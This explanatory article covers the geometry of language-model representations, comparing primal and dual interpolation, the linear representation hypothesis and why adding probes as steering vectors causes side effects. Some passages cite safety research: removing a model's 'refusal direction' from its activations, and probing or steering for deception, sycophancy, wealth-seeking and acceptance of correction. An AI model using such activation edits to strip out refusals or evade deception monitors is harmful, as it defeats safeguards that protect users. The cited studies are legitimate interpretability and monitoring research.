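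Both parts of the proof start from KL divergence written as the Bregman divergence of A. For the dual line, substituting this form turns the forward sum into A(λ) − φ_t·λ plus a constant. This function is convex with gradient φ(λ) − φ_t, so it is smallest where φ(λ) = φ_t. For the primal line, the same substitution shows that the reverse sum at any λ exceeds its value at λ_t by D(P_λ‖P_λ_t), which is never negative, so the sum is smallest at λ_t. Park and colleagues adapt the argument from a 2005 result on Bregman divergences but drop its assumption that A is strictly convex.

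The numbers for the three midpoints bear this out:

| Midpoint | Paris | Berlin | the | Average reverse KL | Average forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| primal | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.529 | 0.973 | 0.731 |
| shortest path | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.290 | 1.091 | 0.522 |
| dual | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 1.203 | 0.501 |

Another choice is the point that minimises the average of the divergences taken in both orders. Nielsen and Nock (2007) prove in *On the Centroids of Symmetrized Bregman Divergences* that this point is unique, and find it by searching along a geodesic between the two one-sided answers. In the example it is roughly (0.320, 0.320, 0.360), close but not equal to the shortest-path midpoint.

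Park and colleagues compare the primal line to AND and the dual line to OR. Reverse KL is large when the interpolated distribution gives high probability to a word that is very unlikely at an endpoint. "Berlin" has probability 0.40 at the dual midpoint but only 0.01 in the first context, so this word alone adds 0.40 × log 40, or about 1.48 nats, to the divergence from that context. The primal line avoids such large terms by moving probability to words that are plausible in both contexts. Forward KL is large when the interpolated distribution gives low probability to a word that is likely at an endpoint, so the dual line keeps both capitals likely.

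The AND is stricter when each endpoint gives a lower probability to the words the other favors. If each context gave the wrong capital 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and the right one 0.7999, the primal midpoint would give "the" a probability of 0.918. The dual midpoint would still give each capital 0.40 and "the" 0.20.

Statisticians use both operations to combine the forecasts of two experts. Averaging the probabilities is called linear pooling, and taking a rescaled geometric mean is called logarithmic pooling, or a product of experts. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) notes that products tend to give more concentrated distributions than mixtures. Both pooling methods belong to a family called Hölder pooling, which *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) describes with a parameter that runs from 0 for the logarithmic pool to 1 for the linear pool. At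 0.5, the method averages the square roots of the probabilities, as one does to find the midpoint of the shortest path.

In related work, *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) treats the sum of two word vectors as an AND of the words' meanings and constructs other linear operations for OR and NOT.

### Interpolating between real contexts

Park and colleagues drew the primal and dual lines between a language model's representations of two contexts, one where the expected next word is "Paris" and one where it is "Berlin". Near the middle of the primal line, the two capitals became less probable, and words that fit both contexts, such as "the" and "called", became more probable. On the dual line, the probability stayed spread over the likely words of both contexts.

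They did the same in a CLIP model, with the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" as endpoints and a set of pictures as the items. A picture of a black-and-white dog was substantially more probable at the primal midpoint than at either endpoint. A mixture cannot produce this, because an average of two probabilities cannot exceed both of them.

These examples are illustrations, not a measurement over many pairs of contexts. Much of the primal result also follows from the formula, because any item with the same probability at both endpoints must have a higher probability at the midpoint, and all such items gain by the same factor, about 2.65 in the three-word example. The black-and-white dog looks like a combination of two concepts, but "the" is a word that could come next in both texts and has nothing to do with what Paris and Berlin share. The AND therefore applies to outputs, and it is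 an AND of meanings only where the shared outputs express the shared meaning.

### When the vocabulary is larger than the dimension

Park and colleagues describe the dual line as a linear mixture of the two endpoint distributions. This description is exact when there are three words and two coordinates. A language model has far more words than coordinates, so many different distributions share the same average vector. The dual line then matches the mixture's average vector, but the softmax may be unable to produce the mixture itself.

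In a simple case, the unembedding vectors of four words are the corners of a square: man (0, 0), woman (1, 0), king (0, 1) and queen (1, 1). *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) uses the parallelogram of these words as an example of how unembedding vectors can prevent a model from producing a desired distribution. Since king + woman = man + queen as vectors, P(king)P(woman) = P(man)P(queen) for every λ.

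Suppose one context gives "king" probability 0.81, "queen" and "man" 0.09 each, and "woman" 0.01, and another context swaps the values for "king" and "woman". The even mixture gives "king" and "woman" 0.41 each and the other two words 0.09 each, which violates the equation. Its average vector is (0.5, 0.5), and the only softmax distribution with that average gives all four words 0.25. This distribution is the dual midpoint, and it gives "man" and "queen" almost three times their probability in either context. The primal midpoint is the same distribution, so AND and OR don't differ in this example.

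The dual line guarantees the best available softmax approximation to the mixture. The weighted forward KL in Proposition 2.1 equals a constant plus the KL divergence with the mixture as its first argument and P_λ as its second, so minimising one minimises the other. *Optimally approximating exponential families* (Rauh, 2011) gives the general result: if limiting cases are included, every distribution has a unique closest member of the family in this sense, and it is the member with the same average vector. For softmax, it also has the highest entropy of all distributions with that average. In the four-word case, the remaining divergence is about 0.22 nats. The primal line needs no approximation, because a rescaled geometric mean of two softmax distributions is always another softmax distribution.

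It is less clear how much this matters in a large model. The underlying limit is called the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if the matrix of true log-probabilities over all contexts has rank above d + 1, a softmax with d coordinates must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. But *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that two coordinates are enough to give the most likely next word its correct probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary.

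*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested the limit using next-token distributions estimated from text. It fitted scores of rank 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the error was far smaller than that of even the largest trained model it examined. Scores of limited rank may therefore approximate natural distributions quite well. But the unembedding vectors were chosen as part of the fit, while the dual line has to use the model's existing ones. Also, a mixture of the next-token distributions from two unrelated contexts need not resemble any distribution found in natural text.

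## Does this geometry support the claim that concepts are encoded linearly?

A straight line between two representations passes through different distributions in λ than in φ, so anyone who claims that models encode concepts as directions should specify which space the directions belong to and what they can be used for. Few studies do this. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of the papers they reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

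### Several claims under one name

A single counterexample refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, but none can refute the weak version, that some are, because its defenders can always reply that the feature tested was not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They also distinguish between whether a linear function can recover a feature from the representation and whether the model uses that representation to produce its output. A probe is evidence only that the feature can be recovered, and showing that the model uses the representation requires an intervention.

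How well a linear probe detects a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Their survey describes an experiment on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified whether a square held a black or a white disc were right only 62–75% of the time. When the probes instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

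Researchers can also move between claims within one study without noticing. Yao and colleagues give the example of work by Arditi and colleagues on refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues computed one difference-of-means vector. They added it to the activations, which depends on its length, and separately removed each activation's component along it, which depends only on the line it lies on. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues took both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but point out that the two results support different claims, because a displacement and a line are different mathematical objects.

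### From word pairs to probes and steering vectors

In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues also connected the three senses of linear encoding (shared directions, probing and steering). If the differences between the output vectors in a concept's word pairs all point along one vector β, β also works as a probe. Unlike a probe fitted to a sample of text, β can't pick up accidental correlations in that sample, because it is computed from the output vectors alone.

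Steering requires a different vector. Adding v to λ changes the log-odds between two words by the inner product of v with the difference between their unembedding vectors. To change gender without changing language, v must have a positive inner product with the gender vector and a zero inner product with the language vector.

Suppose four words have the unembedding vectors king (0, 0), queen (2, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (3, 1). The gender vector is then (2, 0) and the English ⇒ French vector is (1, 1). Adding the gender vector to λ raises the log-odds of female over male by 4, but also raises the log-odds of French over English by 2, which multiplies the odds of French by about 7.4. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of female over male by 2 and leaves the log-odds of French over English unchanged.

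Park and colleagues use what they call a causal inner product to convert a probe β into a steering vector Mβ. The inner product has the form βᵀMβ′, where M is a positive definite matrix, and is defined to make the vectors of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. Mβ meets both conditions for steering. Its ordinary inner product with the vector of every causally separable concept is zero by definition, and its inner product with β is positive because M is positive definite.

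Finding M directly would require the vectors of very many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the value of one concept reveals nothing about the value of a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for example, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the vocabulary and need not hold for running text. It narrows M down to a family with d free positive numbers. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to one, which gives

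M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

This is the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every word counted equally. For steering, the free numbers affect only the length of a concept's steering vector. Its direction is fixed because it must be orthogonal to the vectors of the d − 1 other concepts in the basis. For the four words above, Cov(γ)⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5), and it turns the gender vector (2, 0) into (2, −2), which points the same way as (1, −1).

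Park and colleagues tested all three senses on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, plurals, gender, capitalization and translation. For all of them except thing ⇒ part, the difference within a word pair lined up with the average direction of the concept's other pairs far better than differences between random words did. A French ⇒ Spanish vector, built only from word pairs, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male ⇒ female vector did not. Adding the gender steering vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

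### How much does near-orthogonality prove?

Most of the 27 concept vectors were also nearly orthogonal to one another under the causal inner product, as the theory predicts for separable concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha et al., 2024) argues that this would have happened anyway. Using Cov(γ)⁻¹ amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors, or rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction. If the space had at least as many dimensions as there are words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented system of categories would then show the predicted geometry. Real models have far fewer dimensions than words, but random vectors in high dimensions are almost orthogonal too. In 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.022.

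Their experiments support this. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the vector for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative inner products. Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same results as real ones. Real categories also gave the same results when Golechha and colleagues replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

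Part of this criticism concerns *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the framework from word pairs to categories such as "animal". The published version includes controls that answer some of the criticism. For each of 593 noun categories, Park and colleagues estimated a vector from 70% of the category's words, then projected the held-out members and random words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members scored near 1 and the random words near 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0. Whitening applies equally to shuffled vectors, so it cannot explain why held-out members of real categories share a direction.

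The controls for orthogonality are less convincing. The theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", because making an animal more likely should not change which kind it is. When Park and colleagues used all the words, shuffled vectors were also orthogonal in this way, because every word in the mammal list is also in the animal list. They then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words, so the animal sample no longer contained every word in the mammal sample. Only the real vectors stayed orthogonal, which supports the prediction.

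Another control replaced the parent category with a random one, and the cosine moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues object that this would happen whatever the words mean. If a child vector c and a random vector r are nearly orthogonal, then (c − r)·r is about −r·r, so the cosine between c − r and r is about −0.71 when c and r have equal length.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept that whitening alone can produce near-orthogonality, so they focus on the pairs of concepts that are not orthogonal. They computed vectors for 28 contrasts between eight languages in three models. The pairs of contrasts that departed from orthogonality tended to involve related languages, a pattern that random vectors would not produce. The original 27 concepts had shown a similar pattern, with verb forms overlapping each other and capitalization overlapping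 most of the translation concepts, perhaps because German capitalizes all nouns. These departures are better evidence of meaningful structure than the many values near zero. But adding the vectors to representations changed log-odds systematically while giving only limited control over the generated text.

### Why training might favour linear structure

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) model contexts and next words as expressions of shared hidden concepts. In this model, the training objective (softmax with cross-entropy) and the implicit bias of gradient descent (its tendency to reach one kind of solution among many that fit equally well) together promote linear representations.

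The mechanism is simplest when the context vectors are fixed and the next word is always either "king" or "queen". Minimizing cross-entropy is then a logistic regression with weight vector γ_queen − γ_king. If a hyperplane separates the two kinds of context perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weight vector grows, so no length is optimal, but gradient descent still converges to the direction that separates them by the widest margin. If "man" and "woman" require the same division of contexts, their difference converges to the same direction, so the two differences become parallel.

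Gradient descent may also explain why Euclidean geometry sometimes works. Stretching the representation space and compensating in the unembedding vectors leaves the loss unchanged, but the steps of gradient descent depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its parameters. Jiang and colleagues show that this can favor Euclidean geometry, with independent concepts almost orthogonal. The theory gives a reason to expect linear structure but doesn't guarantee it for any particular concept, because real networks train their context and unembedding vectors together, on concepts much messier than those in the theoretical model.

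Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what representations an image model needs to recognize familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a person on a cat when the training pictures show only cats on people. They require that linear classifiers trained on a subset of the combinations classify all the others correctly, and that training on a different valid subset give the same probabilities. For concepts with two values each, they prove that each representation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changing different concepts must move the representation in orthogonal directions. CLIP and similar models partly have this structure, and those that have more of it do better on unseen combinations. But the proof assumes linear classifiers, so it can't explain why a model's features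 should be linearly readable.

How often terms occur together in the training data may also affect whether a model encodes their relation linearly. Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who found a linear map from subject to object for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for those whose terms do so less often, such as company and CEO. This is a correlation, and it is unknown whether frequency causes the linear structure.

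### Which linear properties must equivalent models share?

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) considers models that give the same probabilities in every context. It proves that, under certain conditions, some linear patterns hold either in all of these models or in none.

Parallel word pairs show why this is plausible. Within the part of the space that affects the scores, γ_queen − γ_king and γ_woman − γ_man are parallel exactly when the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are the same multiple of the log-odds of "woman" over "man" in every context. This condition depends only on probabilities, so it holds for all equivalent models or for none.

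Suppose one appends the question "Is the text written in English?" to a passage. A model represents this question linearly if, for the relevant answers, a fixed linear map plus a constant turns the representation of the passage into the representation of the passage with the question. A linear probe on the representation of the passage alone can then predict the model's answer. Marconato and colleagues' main theorem is that all equivalent models share this property if it involves only parts of the representation that affect the output.

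The condition matters because equivalent models can differ freely in the parts of λ that don't affect the probabilities. For example, the second coordinate of λ has no effect in the three-word model without "friend". One model could store a fact there in a linearly readable form and another could scramble it without changing the output. Likewise, two vectors that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in the other if the comparison includes these unused parts.

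When the context vectors and the unembedding differences each span all d dimensions, two equivalent models of the same width differ only by an invertible matrix, which preserves parallel lines but not angles. The result therefore supports claims about shared directions and linear probes, but not about Euclidean orthogonality. However, Yao and colleagues note that the common penalty on a probe's squared length makes its fit depend on the coordinates.

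The theorem also requires the two models to share a vocabulary and assign exactly equal probabilities, but the probabilities of separately trained models never match exactly. Marconato and colleagues observe that two models would be equivalent if both could represent the true distribution and reached the best possible fit, but they acknowledge that real models may fall short of this.

### Circles, spirals and the last layer

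Not every feature is a single direction. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles inside GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Other studies found spirals for the numbers that several models use in two-digit addition, and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. In an older kind of recurrent network, token position formed concentric layers.

Circular representations count less against weaker claims of linearity. As Yao and colleagues point out, a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace, as a line is. If the days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, a linear probe can still separate those at the top from those at the bottom. But no single vector takes every day to the next. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so adding the Monday step to Thursday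 gives a point off the circle.

The theory covers less than its users often assume. Lee and colleagues stress that the results of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the vector that enters the final softmax, because they depend on its inner products with the unembedding vectors. A result about word pairs at the output therefore cannot by itself justify a steering vector for honesty in a middle layer. Yet experiments tend to find the most accurate linear probes and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and many of the non-linear examples come from the last layer. It is an open problem why the theory and the experiments point to different layers.

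### The causal inner product as the Fisher metric at one point

At the last layer, where the theory does apply, the causal inner product has a simple relation to the Fisher information metric. The relation is a derivation from the two definitions, not one of Park and colleagues' theorems. At λ = 0 every score is zero, so softmax gives every word the same probability. H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current probabilities, so

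H(0) = Cov(γ) and therefore M = H(0)⁻¹

The steering vector Mβ is H(0)⁻¹β. A small step δ changes the dual coordinate φ by about Hδ, so at λ = 0 a small step along this vector moves φ along β.

The causal inner product therefore uses the Fisher metric at a single representation, λ = 0, for every context. No ordinary text leads a model to that representation, where a fragment of computer code has the same probability as "the". A uniform distribution over 262,000 tokens has an entropy of about 12.5 nats, compared with 2.3 for one spread evenly over ten plausible words. The fixed matrix is still practical, because it needs to be computed only once and does not become nearly degenerate when the model is confident, as H can.

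In the three-word model from earlier, causal steering with the fixed matrix raises the probability of "friend", which should stay at 0.20. The model has "father" at (−1, 0), "mother" at (1, 0) and "friend" at (2, 1), with starting probabilities of 0.72, 0.08 and 0.20. Multiplying the probe (2, 0) by the inverse of the uniform covariance gives (3, −6), so causal steering moves λ along (1, −2). When "father" and "mother" become equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.353, and "friend" has risen to about 0.294.

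In 2026, Park and colleagues objected to judging an edit by log-odds, as their own earlier tests had done for "king" and "King" when steering toward "queen". The same model illustrates why. Suppose we steer so that "mother" becomes as likely as "father" while the log-odds between "friend" and "father" stay the same. "Father" and "mother" then each have probability 0.439, and "friend" drops from 0.20 to 0.122, a loss of almost two fifths. For "friend" to stay at 0.20, its log-odds against "father" must rise by a specific amount.

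A small average change in log-odds can also hide large changes in individual pairs. In the work on categories, Park and colleagues added a plant ⇒ animal vector and measured its effect on pairs of one mammal and one reptile. The average change in log-odds was only −0.06, but the standard deviation across pairs was 1.22. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds between the two animals in a pair by about 3.4.

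### Linear to read, curved to change

In the three-word model, a linear probe reads gender without error. Now write λ = (a, b) and require "friend" to keep its probability of 0.20. The softmax formula then gives

b = log(½ cosh a) − 2a

where cosh a = (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ)/2. This is a curve. Its slope is −2.8 at the start, −2 where the two parents are equally likely, and −1.2 where "mother" has nine times the probability of "father". The fixed vector (1, −2) has the right slope only at the middle one of these points.

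The bend is mild here. A straight line from the start to the correct endpoint, where "father" and "mother" both have probability 0.40, would raise the probability of "friend" to at most about 0.22 along the way. But the slope of that line, about −2.46, depends on the probabilities in the starting context, so we can't get it from the probe alone or from any matrix that is the same for every context.

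## Why does adding a probe to a representation cause side effects?

Euclidean steering moves the representation in the probe's direction, whatever the context. In the three-word model, the probe β is (2, 0), so adding tβ raises the first coordinate of λ and leaves the second unchanged. But the probability of "friend" stays constant only if the second coordinate falls. The table shows what happens as the female share rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

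| t | Female share | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.720 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| 0.549 | 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.789 |
| 1.099 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.953 |

At the end, "mother" is nine times as likely as "father", as intended. But "friend" has risen from 0.20 to about 0.953, and "mother", after peaking at about 0.12, is less likely than before the edit. The KL divergence of the original distribution from the steered one is about 3.36 nats. A clean edit to the same female share, with "father" at 0.08, "mother" at 0.72 and "friend" still at 0.20, would have given a divergence of 1.41 nats. The other 1.95 nats are the divergence of the off-target distribution.

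### Probes are not displacements

A displacement is a change in λ, but a probe is a function of λ, and such functions form a space of their own, the dual space. Adding a probe to λ is therefore what Park and colleagues call a type mismatch. The unembedding vectors also turn representations into scores, so they belong to the dual space as well, and so does their average φ. (Dual steering, the remedy that Park and colleagues propose, adds β to φ instead.)

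A probe divides the representation space into parallel planes of equal score. Adding β to λ moves at right angles to these planes, so it reaches the target score at the point nearest to λ_0 in Euclidean distance. That point is the best choice only if Euclidean distance is the right distance to use. Similarly, if a map has been stretched in one direction, the path that crosses its contour lines at right angles is generally not the steepest path on the ground. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about steering inside a network, arguing that turning a probe into a displacement requires a metric and that additive steering implicitly uses the identity matrix.

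Like Euclidean distance itself, the result therefore depends on how the model stores its vectors. Multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix M and every representation by (M⁻¹)ᵀ, so that all the scores stay the same. The probe that gives the same readings as before is now Mβ. Adding tMβ to the new representation and translating back gives

λ_0 + t·MᵀMβ

in the original coordinates. With a suitable M, this recipe can move λ along any vector whose inner product with β is positive.

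For example, let M have the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). This moves "friend" from (2, 1) to (0, 1) and leaves "father", "mother" and the probe unchanged. Adding the probe in the new coordinates is the same as moving along (1, −2) in the old ones, as causal steering did. "Friend" again rises at first but is back at 0.20 when the female share reaches 0.9. The probe makes no errors in either version of the model, but adding it leaves "friend" at 0.953 in the original coordinates and 0.20 in the new ones.

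Even the length of the step depends on the units. Doubling every representation halves the probe, and adding the halved probe to a doubled representation has a quarter of the original effect. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that always returns zero. Any useful rule therefore also needs an inner product.

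### Which words gain probability

Adding tβ raises the score of each item y by t(β·γ_y), so it multiplies the odds of y against y′ by

exp(t β·(γ_y − γ_y′))

In the original three-word model, β·γ_y is −2 for "father", 2 for "mother" and 4 for "friend". Raising the female share from 0.1 to 0.9 requires t = log 3, which multiplies the odds of "mother" against "father" by 81 and the odds of "friend" against "father" by 729. The odds of "friend" increase more, even though the word carries no gender, because its vector extends further along the probe than the vector of "mother" does.

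An unrelated word can gain probability without lying that far out. For a small step, a word's probability rises whenever its β·γ_y is above the current average, β·φ. People usually steer contexts in which the base words are likely, and these words have low values of β·γ_y, so the average starts low. A word whose value is halfway between those of "father" and "mother" therefore gains probability at first, as "friend" did in the second version of the model, until "mother" becomes likely enough to raise the average above that word's value.

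Park and colleagues give an example from a real language model in which the text ends with "costs US taxpayers to build and" and the aim is to change verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains". Partway through Euclidean steering, the unrelated word "to" gained a significant share of the probability. Park and colleagues also explain that, in dual coordinates, the steering path typically runs through the deep interior of the convex hull of the unembedding vectors, where irrelevant tokens have noticeable probabilities.

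As t grows, softmax eventually assigns nearly all the probability to the item with the largest β·γ_y. This item may not express the concept.

### Euclidean steering as a reverse KL projection

The type mismatch disappears if the vector is a displacement. One such vector is the difference of means between two groups of representations, which Park and colleagues call the primal mean difference. They then consider a displacement δ for which δ·φ predicts the concept from the dual coordinate φ, as β·λ did from λ.

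Adding a multiple of δ to λ_0 (Euclidean steering) gives the distribution with the smallest reverse KL divergence, D(P_λ‖P_λ_0), on the plane where δ·φ has its target value. As a function of φ, this divergence equals A*(φ) − φ·λ_0 plus a constant, so its gradient is λ − λ_0. At the minimum on the plane, the gradient must be perpendicular to the plane and therefore a multiple of δ, so λ = λ_0 + tδ.

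Unfortunately, the reverse divergence rewards leakage. Suppose that all the counterfactual pairs have the same share of target words, and let S(λ) be the total probability of the pairs. Then

D(P_λ‖P_λ_0) = S(λ) × D_concept + D_off

where D_concept is the reverse divergence within a pair and D_off is that of the off-target distribution. The steered distribution comes first, so its own pair total is the weight on D_concept. Moving probability out of the pairs makes the change of concept cheaper. If the original distribution came first, the weight would be the original pair total, which steering cannot alter.

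The three-word model shows that a vector of the right type can still cause a large side effect. Raising the female share from 0.1 to 0.9 makes D_concept about 1.758 nats. The clean edit, which keeps S at 0.80, has a reverse KL of 1.41 nats. Letting S fall to about 0.41 reduces the reverse KL to 1.08 nats, the minimum for this change in female share, but raises "friend" from 0.20 to 0.59. Euclidean steering along (1, −1.2) produces exactly this distribution.

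### When Euclidean steering works well

If the pairs' total probability stays roughly constant during steering, the concept term is fixed for a given target, so minimising the whole divergence also minimises D_off. Park and colleagues expect this when words in counterfactual pairs have almost all the probability in the given context and the direction suits the concept, for example by having a larger inner product with every paired word than with any neutral word. Steering then moves probability mostly among the paired words. The three-word model doesn't meet this inner-product condition, because the neutral word "friend" has the largest inner product of all.

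The primal mean difference often keeps the pair total steady in their experiments, and the toy model suggests why. The mirror image of the starting context gives "father" probability 0.08, "mother" 0.72 and "friend" 0.20. The difference between the two contexts' representations is about (2.20, −4.39), which lies along (1, −2). Adding it to the starting context leads to the mirror image, and the pair total dips only from 0.80 to 0.71 on the way. Because "friend" has probability 0.20 in both contexts, the difference includes the fall in the second coordinate needed for "friend" to end at 0.20, whereas adding the probe (2, 0) leaves that coordinate unchanged.

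However, the mean difference, like a fitted probe, can also pick up differences between the examples that are unrelated to the target concept. Park and colleagues also found that Euclidean steering could significantly change the ranking of off-target items even when it kept their KL divergence low.

### Why good detectors can be poor steering vectors

Another reason not to add a probe is statistical. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (c + n, n), where c is the concept and n is unrelated noise that affects both coordinates. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers c exactly. But when only the concept changes, the activation moves along (1, 0). Adding the probe would also lower the second coordinate, which doesn't depend on the concept.

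*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls the probe a filter and the mean difference a pattern, terms from brain imaging research. A least-squares probe is proportional to the inverse covariance of the activations times the mean difference, so the probe and the mean difference point the same way for every concept only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

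In practice, a probe's weights and the mean difference can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance gave almost the same vector as the mean difference, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between that vector and the weights was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The weights also changed more than that vector did when the probe was trained on different parts of the data.

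Mean differences may not always steer better. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of direction on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected the behaviour best on new kinds of data, and the mean difference steered best. For sycophancy, a mean difference detected best, and a form of logistic regression that learns which tokens to weight steered best. They suspect that the data caused part of this reversal, because the sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in their last word. They also never tried steering with the mean difference that detected sycophancy best.

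Adding more of one of the logistic-regression directions made the model judge transcripts as less deceptive, the opposite of the intended effect. This is weak evidence, because the effect was under a tenth of the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts and the test set had only 54 examples. Steering also changed the model's judgments of transcripts much more than it changed the text the model wrote.

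### Side effects across many behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on a larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three language models with mean differences and had another model score the generated text for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance.

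Many of the side effects were asymmetric. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two steering vectors cannot predict this asymmetry because it is the same in either order. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%.

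Distinguishing probes from displacements makes the asymmetry less surprising. The effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B depends on A's displacement and on the function that reads B. Steering B instead involves a different displacement and a different function, so the two effects can differ, even in sign. Ong and colleagues' forecasting method likewise estimates how a displacement travels through the later layers, then applies a probe for the other behaviour. It correctly predicted the sign of 68–78% of the side effects it flagged as large.

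*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect, and that no activation-steering method dominated prompting when both effects were considered. Some weak interventions improved off-target performance, and reversing their direction removed or reversed the gain.

### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that aligned with texts expressing a concept but suppressed the concept when added. They computed mean differences at the outputs of individual attention heads for five concepts (truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction) in three models, and found such vectors in all 15 combinations of concept and model. One wealth-seeking vector ranked a positive example above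 a negative one 97% of the time, yet adding more of it steadily reduced wealth-seeking.

Torop and colleagues selected the three strongest inverted vectors from each combination, 45 in all, and compared them with 45 that worked normally. This selection shows that inverted vectors are easy to find, but it doesn't show how common they are. They then steered each head and checked whether later heads responded as if the concept were more or less present. The average response distinguished inverted from normal vectors with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using this average to decide when to flip a vector's sign improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

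A wrong metric alone cannot cause this reversal. Suppose q is the true gradient of the concept's expression with respect to the activation. Multiplying q by any positive definite matrix K gives a displacement Kq, whose first-order effect on the concept's expression is q·Kq, which is always positive. A poor choice of K can cause side effects, but a small enough step will still increase the concept's expression.

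But the inverted vectors are mean differences, and a mean difference v need not be a positive multiple of any such Kq. The activations at that head determine whether v separates two sets of texts, while whether adding v promotes the concept depends on q·v, and q depends on all the later layers. The geometry therefore explains why good detection doesn't guarantee the right sign, but not why q·v is negative for these particular vectors. Torop and colleagues likewise describe the response of later heads as a diagnostic correlate, not an explanation.

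Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the first-order effect into factors. The change in the total probability of a concept's words is the covariance, under the current probabilities, between belonging to that set of words and the change in score. They write this covariance as a product of three quantities:

- capacity, the standard deviation of the score changes;
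- responsiveness, which is low when the concept's words are either very unlikely or already almost certain;
- alignment, the correlation between the score changes and membership in the set.

Only alignment can be negative, and in the three-word model it turns negative for "mother" once "friend" dominates. Adding more of an accurate probe therefore eventually makes "mother" less likely, even though the female share keeps rising. In experiments on four language models and 50 concepts, low alignment could also make a vector suppress its own concept.

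A probe can also fail because it has low capacity, meaning that it relies on directions that have little effect on later layers. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by a median of 17% to 118% across the four models, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

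## How does dual steering change a concept with the least disturbance?

Dual steering adds the probe β to the dual coordinate φ, the average unembedding vector under the current probabilities, and lets λ follow:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ_0) + tβ, with t > 0

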